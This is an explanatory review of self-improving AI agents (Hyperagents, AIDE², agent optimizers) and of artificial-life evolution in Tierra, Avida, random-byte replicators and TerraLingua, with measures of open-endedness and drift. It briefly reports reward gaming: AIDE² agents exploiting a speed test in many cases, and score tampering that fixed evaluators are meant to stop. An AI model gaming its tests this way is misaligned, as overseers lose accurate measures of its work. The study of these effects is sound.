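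The rule for choosing parents also differs slightly from the Darwin Gödel Machine's. It replaces the fixed midpoint of 0.5 in the sigmoid with the average of the three best scores so far. When that average is 0.90, an agent that scores 0.95 gets 2.3 times the weight of one that scores 0.80, if they have the same number of working children. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule, it would get 4% more weight.

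A hyperagent still can't change the language model, the tasks, the evaluator or the number of iterations, which are outside the editable program. It also can't change the rule for choosing parents, except in a preliminary experiment. Keeping these parts fixed makes runs comparable and stops agents from tampering with their scores.

### Results in reviewing and robotics

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported median scores on held-out tasks. In one experiment, each run had 100 iterations, and the agents worked on paper review and robot reward design. For paper review, an agent read a machine learning paper and predicted whether a leading conference had accepted it. For robot reward design, it wrote a reward function, a formula that scores the movements of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot then learned by trial and error to raise its score. During evolution the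 robot had to walk forwards, while the held-out task was to raise its body as high as possible.

| Version | Paper review (95% interval) | Robot reward design (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with the initial meta agent making every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
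| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing hand-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates how much the agents learned about judging papers. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right format. Figures in one agent's notes imply that half the papers it reviewed had been successful, so random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5. That score, or the hand-written reviewer's 0.630, is a better baseline for measuring the improvement in judgment.

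This problem affects the robot results less, although many of the initial agent's reward functions didn't run. Hyperagents almost always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often produced rewards that only made it stand tall.

Hyperagents did significantly better than the version with a fixed meta agent on both jobs, so the changes to the meta agent helped. But the size of the advantage is hard to judge, because an agent that failed a short first test in either job got zero on all the remaining training tasks in both. A competent reviewer that couldn't write a working reward function would have scored close to zero, so progress depended heavily on passing both first tests early.

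The lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine wasn't statistically significant. The benefit was that nobody had to adapt Hyperagents to the new jobs.

In coding, where the Darwin Gödel Machine already worked, letting the system edit its own method of improvement brought no visible advantage. Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

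### Measuring an improver

These scores mainly show that the process produced better task agents. A better improver is a separate achievement. It should produce larger gains than another improver given the same starting point and resources. Making an improver editable doesn't guarantee this, since its edits to itself could be useless or harmful. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) sets a similar standard for recursive self-improvement, requiring the changed process to make the next improvement better than a frozen copy of the old process would.

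Zhang and colleagues measure an improver with improvement@k, or imp@k. The test starts with a meta agent M and a task agent A. M stays fixed and produces up to k new task agents from A and its descendants. The new agent with the best validation score, A*, then takes a separate set of test tasks, and

imp@k = test score of A* − test score of A.

Suppose A scores 0.20 on the test and the descendant that did best in validation scores 0.45. The result is 0.25, even if another descendant would have scored 0.50. M stays fixed, so the measure reflects how well M improves task agents, without any contribution from M improving itself.

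The experiment's task was to grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, which the earlier runs had not involved. Each grade had four possible values, and the score was the share of grades that matched those of human experts. Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on reviewing and robotics, choosing one whose descendants had improved a lot within a few generations. They transferred its meta agent, its task agent or both, and allowed 50 iterations.

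| Transferred from the earlier runs | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The transferred task agents scored zero at grading before any further changes, so they brought no grading skill with them. Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agents. This is good evidence that the meta agents had become better at making improvements, and that this ability could work in a new field.

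The meta agents had acquired some general tools for managing long projects, not only those about paper reviewing or robots. One tool recorded every generation's score and compared the average of the latest five with the average of the previous five. Another stored written notes. After one edit, the agent used it to record that the reviewer now accepted 94% of papers and had become less accurate, and to plan stricter rules for rejection.

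The comparison still uses a very weak baseline. The initial task agent scored zero at grading because its output was in the wrong format, and the initial meta agent usually failed to fix that in 50 iterations. Random guesses among the four grades would have scored 0.25, so much of the 0.630 may come from fixing the format. In another experiment, a transferred meta agent started from ProofAutoGrader, a grader that already worked. After 200 iterations, the test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. These gains are much smaller, though a good grader is also harder to improve.

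The measure counts new agents but not the cost of producing them, so a meta agent that spends ten times as much on each edit can look better without being more efficient. The result also depends on the starting agent and the task. *Skill∞* (2026) reduces the dependence on the task by averaging gains over a set of tasks. It evaluates the written instructions a meta agent follows when improving other instructions, then uses the same procedure to improve the meta agent's own instructions.

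### Whether improvement accelerates

Gains can shrink even as the improver gets better. If each round makes the improver 10% more effective, but the next improvement is 20% harder to find, each gain will be about 8% smaller than the last (1.1/1.2 ≈ 0.92).

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a recursive gain as a system helping to produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. Faster progress isn't enough, because more people or machines working in parallel can speed it up even while each improvement takes more work.

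Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of compounding by running the full Hyperagents system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, with the meta agent free to change itself. Runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 (95% interval 0.550–0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510–0.680) for runs that began with the initial agent. The difference was not statistically significant.

They suggest that progress becomes harder at higher scores, which is plausible given that ProofAutoGrader scores 0.670. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, because with five pairs of runs, the exact form of their significance test can reach the usual threshold only if all five differences have the same sign.

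But another comparison also gives little sign of compounding. The transferred system reached 0.630 after 50 iterations with its meta agent frozen. When it could keep improving the meta agent, it reached 0.640 after 200 iterations, a difference of one test question in a hundred.

*Hyperagents* describes its gains as accumulating across runs, a stronger claim than this test supports. The experiments show better agents and improvers that outperform a simple starting point, but, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere, they do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

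### Repeated rounds on new tasks

"Compounding" can also mean, more weakly, that later gains add to earlier ones instead of undoing them. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested this in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* with three methods for improving an agent built on GPT-5.5. They first ran each method on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They then added 10 new tasks, tested the agents on all 22, and gave each method a second round with the same budget.

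| Method | First 12 tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA, which rewrites prompts, improved on the tasks it practised on but scored slightly below the original agent on the new ones. Its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, much of it lessons about particular tasks, and reached 195 after the second round. Meta Harness, which edits the agent's code, made general repairs that carried over well to the new tasks, but it failed to build on them in the second round.

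RELAI-VCL was the only method that improved results on the larger set in its first round and improved them further in its second. It rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang and colleagues credit this rule for the difference and suggest that it also filters out narrow tricks. That may be right, but RELAI-VCL could also edit more parts of the agent than the other two methods, so the experiment doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

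Employees of RELAI, the company that developed the winning method, wrote the paper. The test was small, with each agent attempting every task twice, for 44 attempts on the larger set. RELAI-VCL succeeded on two more attempts in the second round than in the first, a difference that could easily be chance. It had gained seven in the first round on the same set, so its improvement showed no sign of accelerating.

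None of the three methods changed its own procedure between rounds, so the study covers improvements to agents and whether those gains last. It doesn't test whether a system can become better at making improvements.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

The company Weco AI tested more directly whether an improved agent is better at making improvements. Its own report, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), describes AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent. The inner agent improves other code. It trains machine learning models, devises methods for programming-contest problems, and revises the code around language models.

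The inner agent sees only public scores, while the outer loop keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on private data. Every version has the same dollar budget per task, so no version can raise its score just by spending more.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. On four benchmarks that had no role in selection, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' version. On separate tasks in speeding up code for graphics chips, the share of cases that Weco counted as exploiting the speed test fell from 55% to 32%.

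The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, whereas the original always refined its best solution so far. It also sends the language model a short summary instead of the full history, which made typical prompts about fifty times shorter on two of the benchmarks. But a new rule for avoiding lucky high scores never altered a choice when Weco replayed it on the held-out runs. The version from step 47 beat the final agent on two of the four benchmarks, so the last two accepted rewrites were not clear improvements overall.

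Weco calls this loop recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. But the engineers' agent, running on a more capable language model, made the edits throughout. The main run therefore shows that a fixed improver can produce a series of better agents.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test. They argue that self-improvement can overcome diminishing returns only if the new agents are better at running the loop than the agent that discovered them. To test this, they compared how the version from step 47 and the engineers' agent performed in the outer role. Each started with the same inner agent and had three runs of 50 steps.

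The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The evolved agent's average neared its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, which might mean that it needed fewer attempts. Weco considers the test inconclusive because results varied widely between runs, and says that running it enough times to settle the question would be too expensive. A clear win would have shown only that one agent was better at making improvements. To show acceleration, Weco would have to repeat the test with each winner's successors and find that the gains for the same amount of work kept growing.

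## Self-replicating programs and the search for endless novelty

Hyperagents and AIDE² selected which agents to keep by their scores on tasks that people had chosen. Living things have no assigned task. They succeed by leaving descendants, and what helps them do so depends on their rivals, parasites and surroundings. Programs can evolve in the same way if they copy themselves. Researchers in artificial life have studied such programs since about 1990, partly to find out whether evolution keeps producing new things when nobody specifies what they should be.

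### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, treats this memory as living space and processor time as energy. Every program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns to run a few instructions each. Ray wrote the first program by hand. It is 80 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself:

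1. It finds the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts one position from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It releases the copy, which gets its own processor, and goes back to step 2.

The first copy takes 839 steps of computation. After about 400,000 steps, about 375 programs fill 80% of the memory, and the system starts removing programs to make room. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the system removes the one at the top. A program moves up a place when one of its instructions causes an error, unless the program ahead has made more errors. It can move down by carrying out certain difficult instructions correctly. The system therefore removes mostly old and faulty programs, whereas the ageing rule of Real and colleagues is based only on age.

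Nehaniv (2005), in *Self-Replication, Evolvability and Asynchronicity in Stochastic Worlds*, adds limited room and finite lifespans to Lewontin's conditions for evolution, which do not include death. Ray gave a practical reason for finite lifespans, telling the University of Delaware's Messenger that without removal the first programs would live forever and leave no room in memory for others.

Variation comes mainly from copying errors. The system flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in 12 to 31 copies of the ancestor contains an error. It also flips bits elsewhere in memory at a lower rate and occasionally executes an instruction with a small error.

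Random changes to ordinary machine code nearly always break it. Ray made Tierra's language more tolerant of such changes by giving it only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. To jump to another piece of code, a program gives a short pattern such as 0001, and the system searches nearby for the opposite pattern, 1110. No program can write in another's block of memory, but any program can read and run the code there.

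### Parasites and defences

In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. A single flipped bit turns the first pattern into the second. A program with this mutation finds its "end" too early, calculates its length as 45, and copies only its first 45 instructions.

The shortened program has no copying routine, but it can run a neighbour's if one lies within search range, usually 200 to 400 instructions. This does not damage the neighbour, and the shortened program has less to copy, which is an advantage when every program gets the same processor time. If these parasites become too common, many are out of range of a host. Their failed searches count as errors and push them up the removal queue, and the hosts recover. With mutation switched off, the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

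Other forms followed in freely evolving runs:

| Length | Type of program | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | With its own copying routine |
| 45 | Parasite | With a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Resistant host | With its own routine, which the 45-instruction parasite could not exploit for long |
| 51 | Later parasite | With the resistant host's routine |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite | With its own routine, and with the processors of parasites that tried to use it |
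| 61 | Social program | Only next to similar programs |
| 27 | Cheater | By capturing processors as they passed between social programs |

The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite's processor runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine loads the hyper-parasite's position and length into the processor instead of sending it back to the parasite. From then on, the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives, in which programs that depended on similar neighbours could survive. These programs were about a quarter shorter than the ancestor.

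Ray had designed none of these relationships. They arose because each successful program changed the conditions for the others. Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray put programs of 20 different lengths together, without mutation, and after 30 million steps only eight lengths remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 lengths, including the parasite's, remained after 35 million steps.

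The programs also became faster, by a factor of 5.75 within a few hours, as Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. One method was to copy several instructions on each pass through a loop, which human programmers also do to reduce the overhead of repeating it.

Ray called the evolution in Tierra open-ended. Tierra is strong evidence that selection without an assigned task can produce unplanned ways of living. But the first parasite differed by only one bit from a program Ray had written, and every later form was another way of getting copied. Tierra did not show that evolution could build a complex ability over many steps.

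### Avida and the evolution of a complex function

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Its programs copy themselves, as Tierra's do, but they can also earn extra processor time by doing calculations. Researchers choose which calculations to reward, so Avida is partway between Tierra and a system with an assigned task. As with any test, programs can find ways to exploit these rewards.

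In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how a complex ability can evolve. They chose EQU, a logic function that compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. A program needs at least five NAND operations to compute EQU, and the shortest solution the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions.

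Each population began with 3,600 identical programs on a grid. The programs were 50 instructions long and could copy themselves but not perform any logic functions. Each new program replaced the one in a randomly chosen cell, either its parent's or one next to it. Performing one of the simplest functions doubled a program's speed, while performing EQU multiplied it by 32. The rewards for different functions multiplied together, but repeating a function earned nothing more. The runs lasted about 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's speed.

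| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations that could earn a reward only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they tested more different programs on average than those with all nine rewards (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). Without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not preserve the parts from which EQU could be built. No particular simpler function was necessary, however, since EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments where one or two of them went unrewarded.

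Lenski and colleagues traced the whole ancestry of one successful program. EQU appeared after 111 steps, each with one or more mutations; 45 steps were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The step just before EQU disabled the program's ability to compute NAND, a rewarded function, and cut its rate of reproduction by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so this program's way of computing EQU depended on that mutation.

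In five of the 23 successful populations, the step before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that step. A rule that discarded every child worse than its parent would have blocked these three routes. The populations might still have found others, since the successful ones took from 51 to 721 steps.

Critics could say that Lenski and colleagues made EQU too easy to evolve by rewarding a convenient series of simpler functions. The researchers reply that Darwin's theory requires this, because complex features should evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. That answers the objection for the origin of EQU, but people supplied the series, and it ended at EQU. A process that never stops producing new abilities would need to keep creating useful intermediate steps by itself.

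### Replicators without a designed ancestor

Tierra and Avida both begin with a program that a person wrote. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began with random bytes. Their main experiment has 131,072 strings of 64 bytes. The system reads each string as a program in a modified version of Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny programming language, in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In every round, or epoch, it does the following:

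1. It pairs the strings at random and joins each pair into one program of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the joined program for at most 8,192 steps. Some instructions copy bytes from one place to another, so the program can overwrite parts of itself.
3. It cuts the program in half and returns both halves to the population.

There are no scores, births or deaths. A string that copies itself over its partner becomes more common, and if it copies reliably, it can take over the population. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected these takeovers by compressing the whole population, since a file of near-copies shrinks far more than a file of random bytes.

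Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 epochs. They also took over in about half of the runs that had no random mutation and a fixed order of pairings, so mutation was not necessary. To check whether replicators were already present in the random starting material, the researchers stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found that replicators had taken over in only three. When the researchers planted one handwritten replicator at the start, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. They concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

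Two of the same researchers later helped to weaken that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested for replicators directly by running a program with random partners for five rounds and checking how much of it survived. This let them separate a replicator's first appearance from its spread. Using a variant of the original system, they compared pairing programs against generating random ones.

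| Method | Programs tested, on average, to find one replicator |
|---|---|
| Pairing programs and running them | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes in the proportions that paired programs had written | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The last method needed about 53 times fewer programs than pairing. The paper gives a factor of about 25, which fits the number of interactions, since each interaction produces two programs to test. The value 64 helps line up the read and write positions in the two halves.

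Pairing did beat random search that used no knowledge of the language. The faster methods relied on people who knew which bytes were useful, or on the earlier pairing runs. Still, choosing half the bytes from the instructions is simple, and gradual random mutation with the best mix of bytes also found replicators sooner than pairing did. Knierim and colleagues conclude that pairing is not an unusually powerful way to search. Replicators do need it to spread, because programs that never interact cannot overwrite one another.

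They also tested whether replicators had to be built from pieces that were themselves built from smaller pieces. When they set a low limit on such combinations, replicators still appeared but did not take over. Replicators could therefore appear without the build-up of simpler parts that mattered so much for EQU, probably because a working replicator can be very short.

Whether replicators emerge depends heavily on the programming language. With a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over in almost all runs within 1,000 epochs. With SUBLEQ, a language that has only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none emerge after billions of program runs. Their shortest handwritten replicator in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. A modified version of the language allowed one of 25 bytes, but still none emerged. Handwritten replicators spread quickly in both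 versions of SUBLEQ, so the obstacle was finding the first one.

After the takeover, the Forth programs on a two-dimensional grid split into several competing kinds of replicator. But as in Tierra, they mainly evolved different ways of copying themselves.

### A population of language-model agents

Agents built on language models start with far more abilities than a string of machine instructions. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, places 20 of them on a 50-by-50 grid. They need food for energy, and they die when their energy runs out or after 100 time steps. In each step, an agent can take one action, such as moving, giving or stealing energy, or reproducing, which uses energy. It can also send a message to nearby agents.

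A child inherits its parent's personality, a set of numbers between −1 and 1 for traits such as openness, agreeableness and dominance. Each number has a 50% chance of changing by a small random amount. These numbers are part of the language model's instructions. The model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, stays the same for every agent, as do the rules of the world. An agent therefore cannot pass on better code, and evolution in Lewontin's sense acts only on personality.

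In *TerraLingua*, agents' ideas can outlast them through written notes called artifacts. An agent can leave a note in a cell, where other agents can read, edit, take or destroy it. Agents wrote lists of food locations, plans for sharing energy, and in one run a series of orders followed by manifestos against obeying them. These notes are a form of cultural inheritance, which can pass between unrelated agents.

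The researchers varied the conditions, with five runs of up to 3,000 time steps for each.

| Condition | Average survival of the population (time steps) | Notes written per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents cannot read existing notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| No suggested motivation | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
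| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |

Agents told to be creative wrote many notes but hardly gathered food or had children, and their populations lasted about one lifetime. Populations that could not read notes survived longest. *TerraLingua* suggests this was because they had less information to cope with. Each condition had five runs and results varied widely between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

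Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared each new note with all earlier ones and rated its novelty from 0 to 5. In one run, the first note, "Hello, I'm alive!", got a 5. Most notes got zero. Only 0.4% scored above 3 in the standard condition, compared with about 1.6% when food was plentiful and 1.8% when writing a note used energy.

*TerraLingua* argues that new ideas should also build on older ones, because random noise is new too. It therefore traces which notes influenced later ones. The longest chain of influence averaged 175 notes in the standard condition and 102 with plentiful food, and *TerraLingua* takes this as a sign that more culture accumulated in the standard condition. But the standard populations also survived four times as long, so the chains grew more than twice as fast per time step with plentiful food. A chain can also grow through trivial edits, and most notes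 added nothing new by the model's own rating.

Notes clearly helped agents build shared knowledge. When agents could not read them, chains of influence stayed short and groups divided labour less. *TerraLingua* concludes that its world supports open-ended cultural evolution, but the novelty ratings do not establish this. They combine the notes from a whole run, so they cannot show whether new ideas kept arriving or came mostly at the start.

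### How to measure continuing novelty

Artificial life researchers have long needed a way to tell lasting novelty from mere change. As Bullock and Bedau recount, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard introduced evolutionary activity statistics for this purpose. The idea is that a useful new type of program should persist, while a useless one soon disappears. The main statistics are:

- Diversity, D, is the number of types present.
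- A type's activity goes up by one for every sample in which it is present. Mean cumulative activity is the total activity of the types now present, divided by D. (Some versions count copies instead of samples, as *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* does.)
- New activity is the total activity of types that have just passed a threshold of persistence, divided by D.

The threshold comes from a "shadow" run with the same numbers of births and deaths but no selection. Types that persist longer than they would by chance in the shadow run probably have some advantage. Evolution counts as unbounded if new activity stays above zero while diversity or mean cumulative activity keeps growing.

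A later set of measures, MODES, first filters out types whose lineages soon die out, then measures four properties of the rest. Change is the number of types that were absent from the previous sample, and novelty is the number that have never appeared before. Complexity is that of the most complex remaining type, measured, for example, by the number of instructions it cannot do without. Ecology is how evenly the population is spread over the types.

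Here are both sets of measures for an invented population of ten programs. Type A needs 8 of its instructions, B needs 10 and C needs 13. The threshold for new activity is two samples, and all types are assumed to pass the MODES filter.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of each type | A 10 | A 6, B 4 | B 6, C 4 | B 5, C 5 | A 5, C 5 |
| Diversity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
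| Mean cumulative activity | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| New activity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Change | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Novelty | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Complexity | 8 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Ecology (bits) | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In sample 3, B has been present twice and C once, so mean cumulative activity is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. B has just reached the threshold, so new activity is 2/2 = 1. In sample 5, type A returns after dying out, which counts as change but not as novelty. Mean cumulative activity is still rising, but only because old types persist. New activity has fallen to zero, so the population has levelled off even though its composition is still changing.

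Both approaches require researchers to decide in advance what counts as a type. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, instead define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a series of artifacts, which may be programs, designs or anything else, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the artifacts up to t, and let E be the average over chance. The series is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is an even later T′ such that

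E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is learnable if seeing more of the series always helps. For any t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system is open-ended for an observer if its output is novel and learnable. A television showing random noise does not stay novel, because the observer soon learns the overall pattern of the noise and nothing gets harder to predict after that. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels is not learnable, because watching earlier channels does not help the observer predict the next one.

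Suppose an observer predicts the invented population's complexity by always assuming that the latest value will continue. After seeing only sample 1, the observer's errors for samples 2 to 5 are 2, 5, 5 and 5. The novelty condition fails because the errors stop growing after sample 3. The series was learnable for a while, since the error in predicting sample 4 fell from 5 after one sample to 3 after two and zero after three.

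The result depends heavily on the observer. A program that prints 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on is open-ended for someone who always expects the last number to repeat, but offers nothing new to someone who has worked out the rule. Hughes and colleagues accept this dependence and treat human observers as the most important. By their definition, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, was open-ended for human players, who could learn from its moves but kept meeting strategies they had not expected. However, its discoveries were all about Go.

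No finite run can prove that novelty will continue forever. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define finite open-endedness, which lasts up to a stated time. Passing a test for unbounded activity is not proof either. Bedau and his colleagues argued that no known artificial system matched the unbounded activity in the fossil record. Maley (1999), in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, then built a series of toy models, the last of which did show unbounded activity. He found this result underwhelming and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the activity statistics measure.

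### Why runs level off

In Ray's longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion steps, programs stayed near 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps when the system did not favour any particular size. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then took over within one or two million steps, and Ray never saw such a community move on to a much larger or smaller range. These runs were short by current standards. One of the Forth experiments in *Computational Life* ran about 3 billion instructions per second, and at that speed Ray's longest run would take about a second. Some systems may therefore have seemed to level off because researchers stopped them too early, although there are also reasons to expect systems to level off.

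One possible limit on novelty is a fixed environment. In Avida, computing all nine rewarded functions multiplies a program's speed by about 33 million, and no other functions earn a reward. The lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced reached this point at step 306 of 344. After that, a program could gain only by copying itself more efficiently. In Tierra, the environment includes other programs, so it changes as they evolve, but programs still compete only for memory and processor time.

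Limited space also holds evolution back. In one Tierra run where Ray favoured large programs, programs grew past 23,000 instructions. A program of that size and its copy would together take up over three quarters of the usual memory. Larger programs therefore mean smaller populations and fewer variants to select from. In the experiments with random bytes, no program can be longer than 64 bytes.

Copying errors also limit program size. At Tierra's usual error rates, a program of 1,000 instructions picks up an error about once every 1 to 2.5 copies. Two of Ray's communities died out soon after their dominant programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. He had not lowered the error rate as the programs grew, and he suggests that few could still reproduce accurately. More complex programs need more reliable copying, but eliminating errors would remove this source of variation.

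The rules of variation can limit diversity in less obvious ways. When Ecolab, a simulated ecosystem, adds new species, the density of connections between species stays about the same. According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, this is why diversity stays bounded in Ecolab, and only a process that made the connections sparser over time could lift the limit.

Ray pointed out that instruction sets like Tierra's can in principle express any computation, so the language does not strictly rule out complex programs. But evolution has to reach them through a series of programs that can each survive, and the results with SUBLEQ show how much the choice of language can affect that. In Physis, a system Nehaniv describes, programs carry the design of their own processor and instruction set, so these can evolve too. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective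 Intelligence* (2026) draws a similar contrast between *Computational Life*, where the interpreter never changes, and Nils Barricelli's early digital evolution experiments, where "norms", as it calls them, define the rules of interaction.

### Letting the tasks evolve too

If a fixed environment stops progress, one remedy is to let the environment evolve along with the agents. Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley include this idea in their proposal of four conditions for open-ended evolution, which Hughes and colleagues summarise. Individuals must meet some minimum standard to reproduce, and their evolution must create new ways of meeting it. They must also decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and the way the system represents them must not limit how complex they can become.

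POET, an earlier system, evolves environments along with the agents that must handle them, and gradually makes the tasks harder. It thus generates the intermediate steps that researchers had to design for Avida. *TerraLingua* objects that POET still optimizes for a goal set in advance, success at the tasks, and represents those tasks in a fixed way.

AdA is a learning agent that does not evolve in Lewontin's sense. It trains in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variants, and an automatic procedure selects those it can learn most from. Hughes and colleagues consider it open-ended for only about a month of training. Its novelty then levels off, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of its neural network. Changing the tasks can therefore delay this levelling off but not prevent it if they all come from the same limited world.

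Yu and Yang's small experiment on scientific software supports the narrower point that agents should keep changing along with their work. Both runs in which the agents kept evolving reached almost the same low error. Of the two runs with the original agent, one came close to that level and the other stalled at a much higher error. But each run had only 15 rounds and a fixed goal, so the experiment shows a way past one plateau but not whether improvement would have continued.

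Written notes remove some of the older limits, because an agent in *TerraLingua* can write about anything, including new rules for other agents, without waiting for a mutation to its code. But its notes cannot exceed 500 tokens, roughly a page, and the model that writes and reads them never learns from the run. Its world also contains little to write about beyond food, other agents and earlier notes. These limits make the large share of repetitive notes unsurprising, and a richer world might produce fewer of them.

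## Drift when tests cannot tell better from worse

A population can keep changing without getting better. In biology, genetic drift is change caused by chance differences in who leaves offspring, rather than by selection. Populations of agents have an extra source of drift because the outer loop selects by test scores. If those scores don't separate better agents from worse ones, which agents leave descendants is a matter of chance.

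### How chance competes with selection

Suppose one program in a population of ten has a new version of a tool, and the new version is neither better nor worse than the old one. Each generation consists of ten copies of programs drawn at random from the previous generation. The expected number of programs with the new version stays at one, but the actual number changes at random. *Structural Drift* explains that these changes stop only when every program has the same version, which biologists then call fixed. The new version has a 10% chance of becoming fixed, the same chance as any other single program's copy of the tool.

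The geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated how an advantage changes these odds. Suppose there are N individuals, each with a single copy of its genes, and one of them has a mutation that multiplies its reproductive rate by 1 + s. The mutation's chance of fixation is about

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

This is the general formula from *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance*, applied to a single new mutant. The table shows the results for a small advantage and a small disadvantage.

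| Population size | No effect | 1% advantage | 1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% | almost zero |

In a population of ten, a slightly harmful mutation is nearly as likely to take over as a slightly useful one. In a population of 1,000, the useful mutation is 20 times as likely to take over as a neutral one, though it still dies out 98% of the time. Selection begins to outweigh drift when the population size multiplied by the mutation's fitness advantage is around 1.

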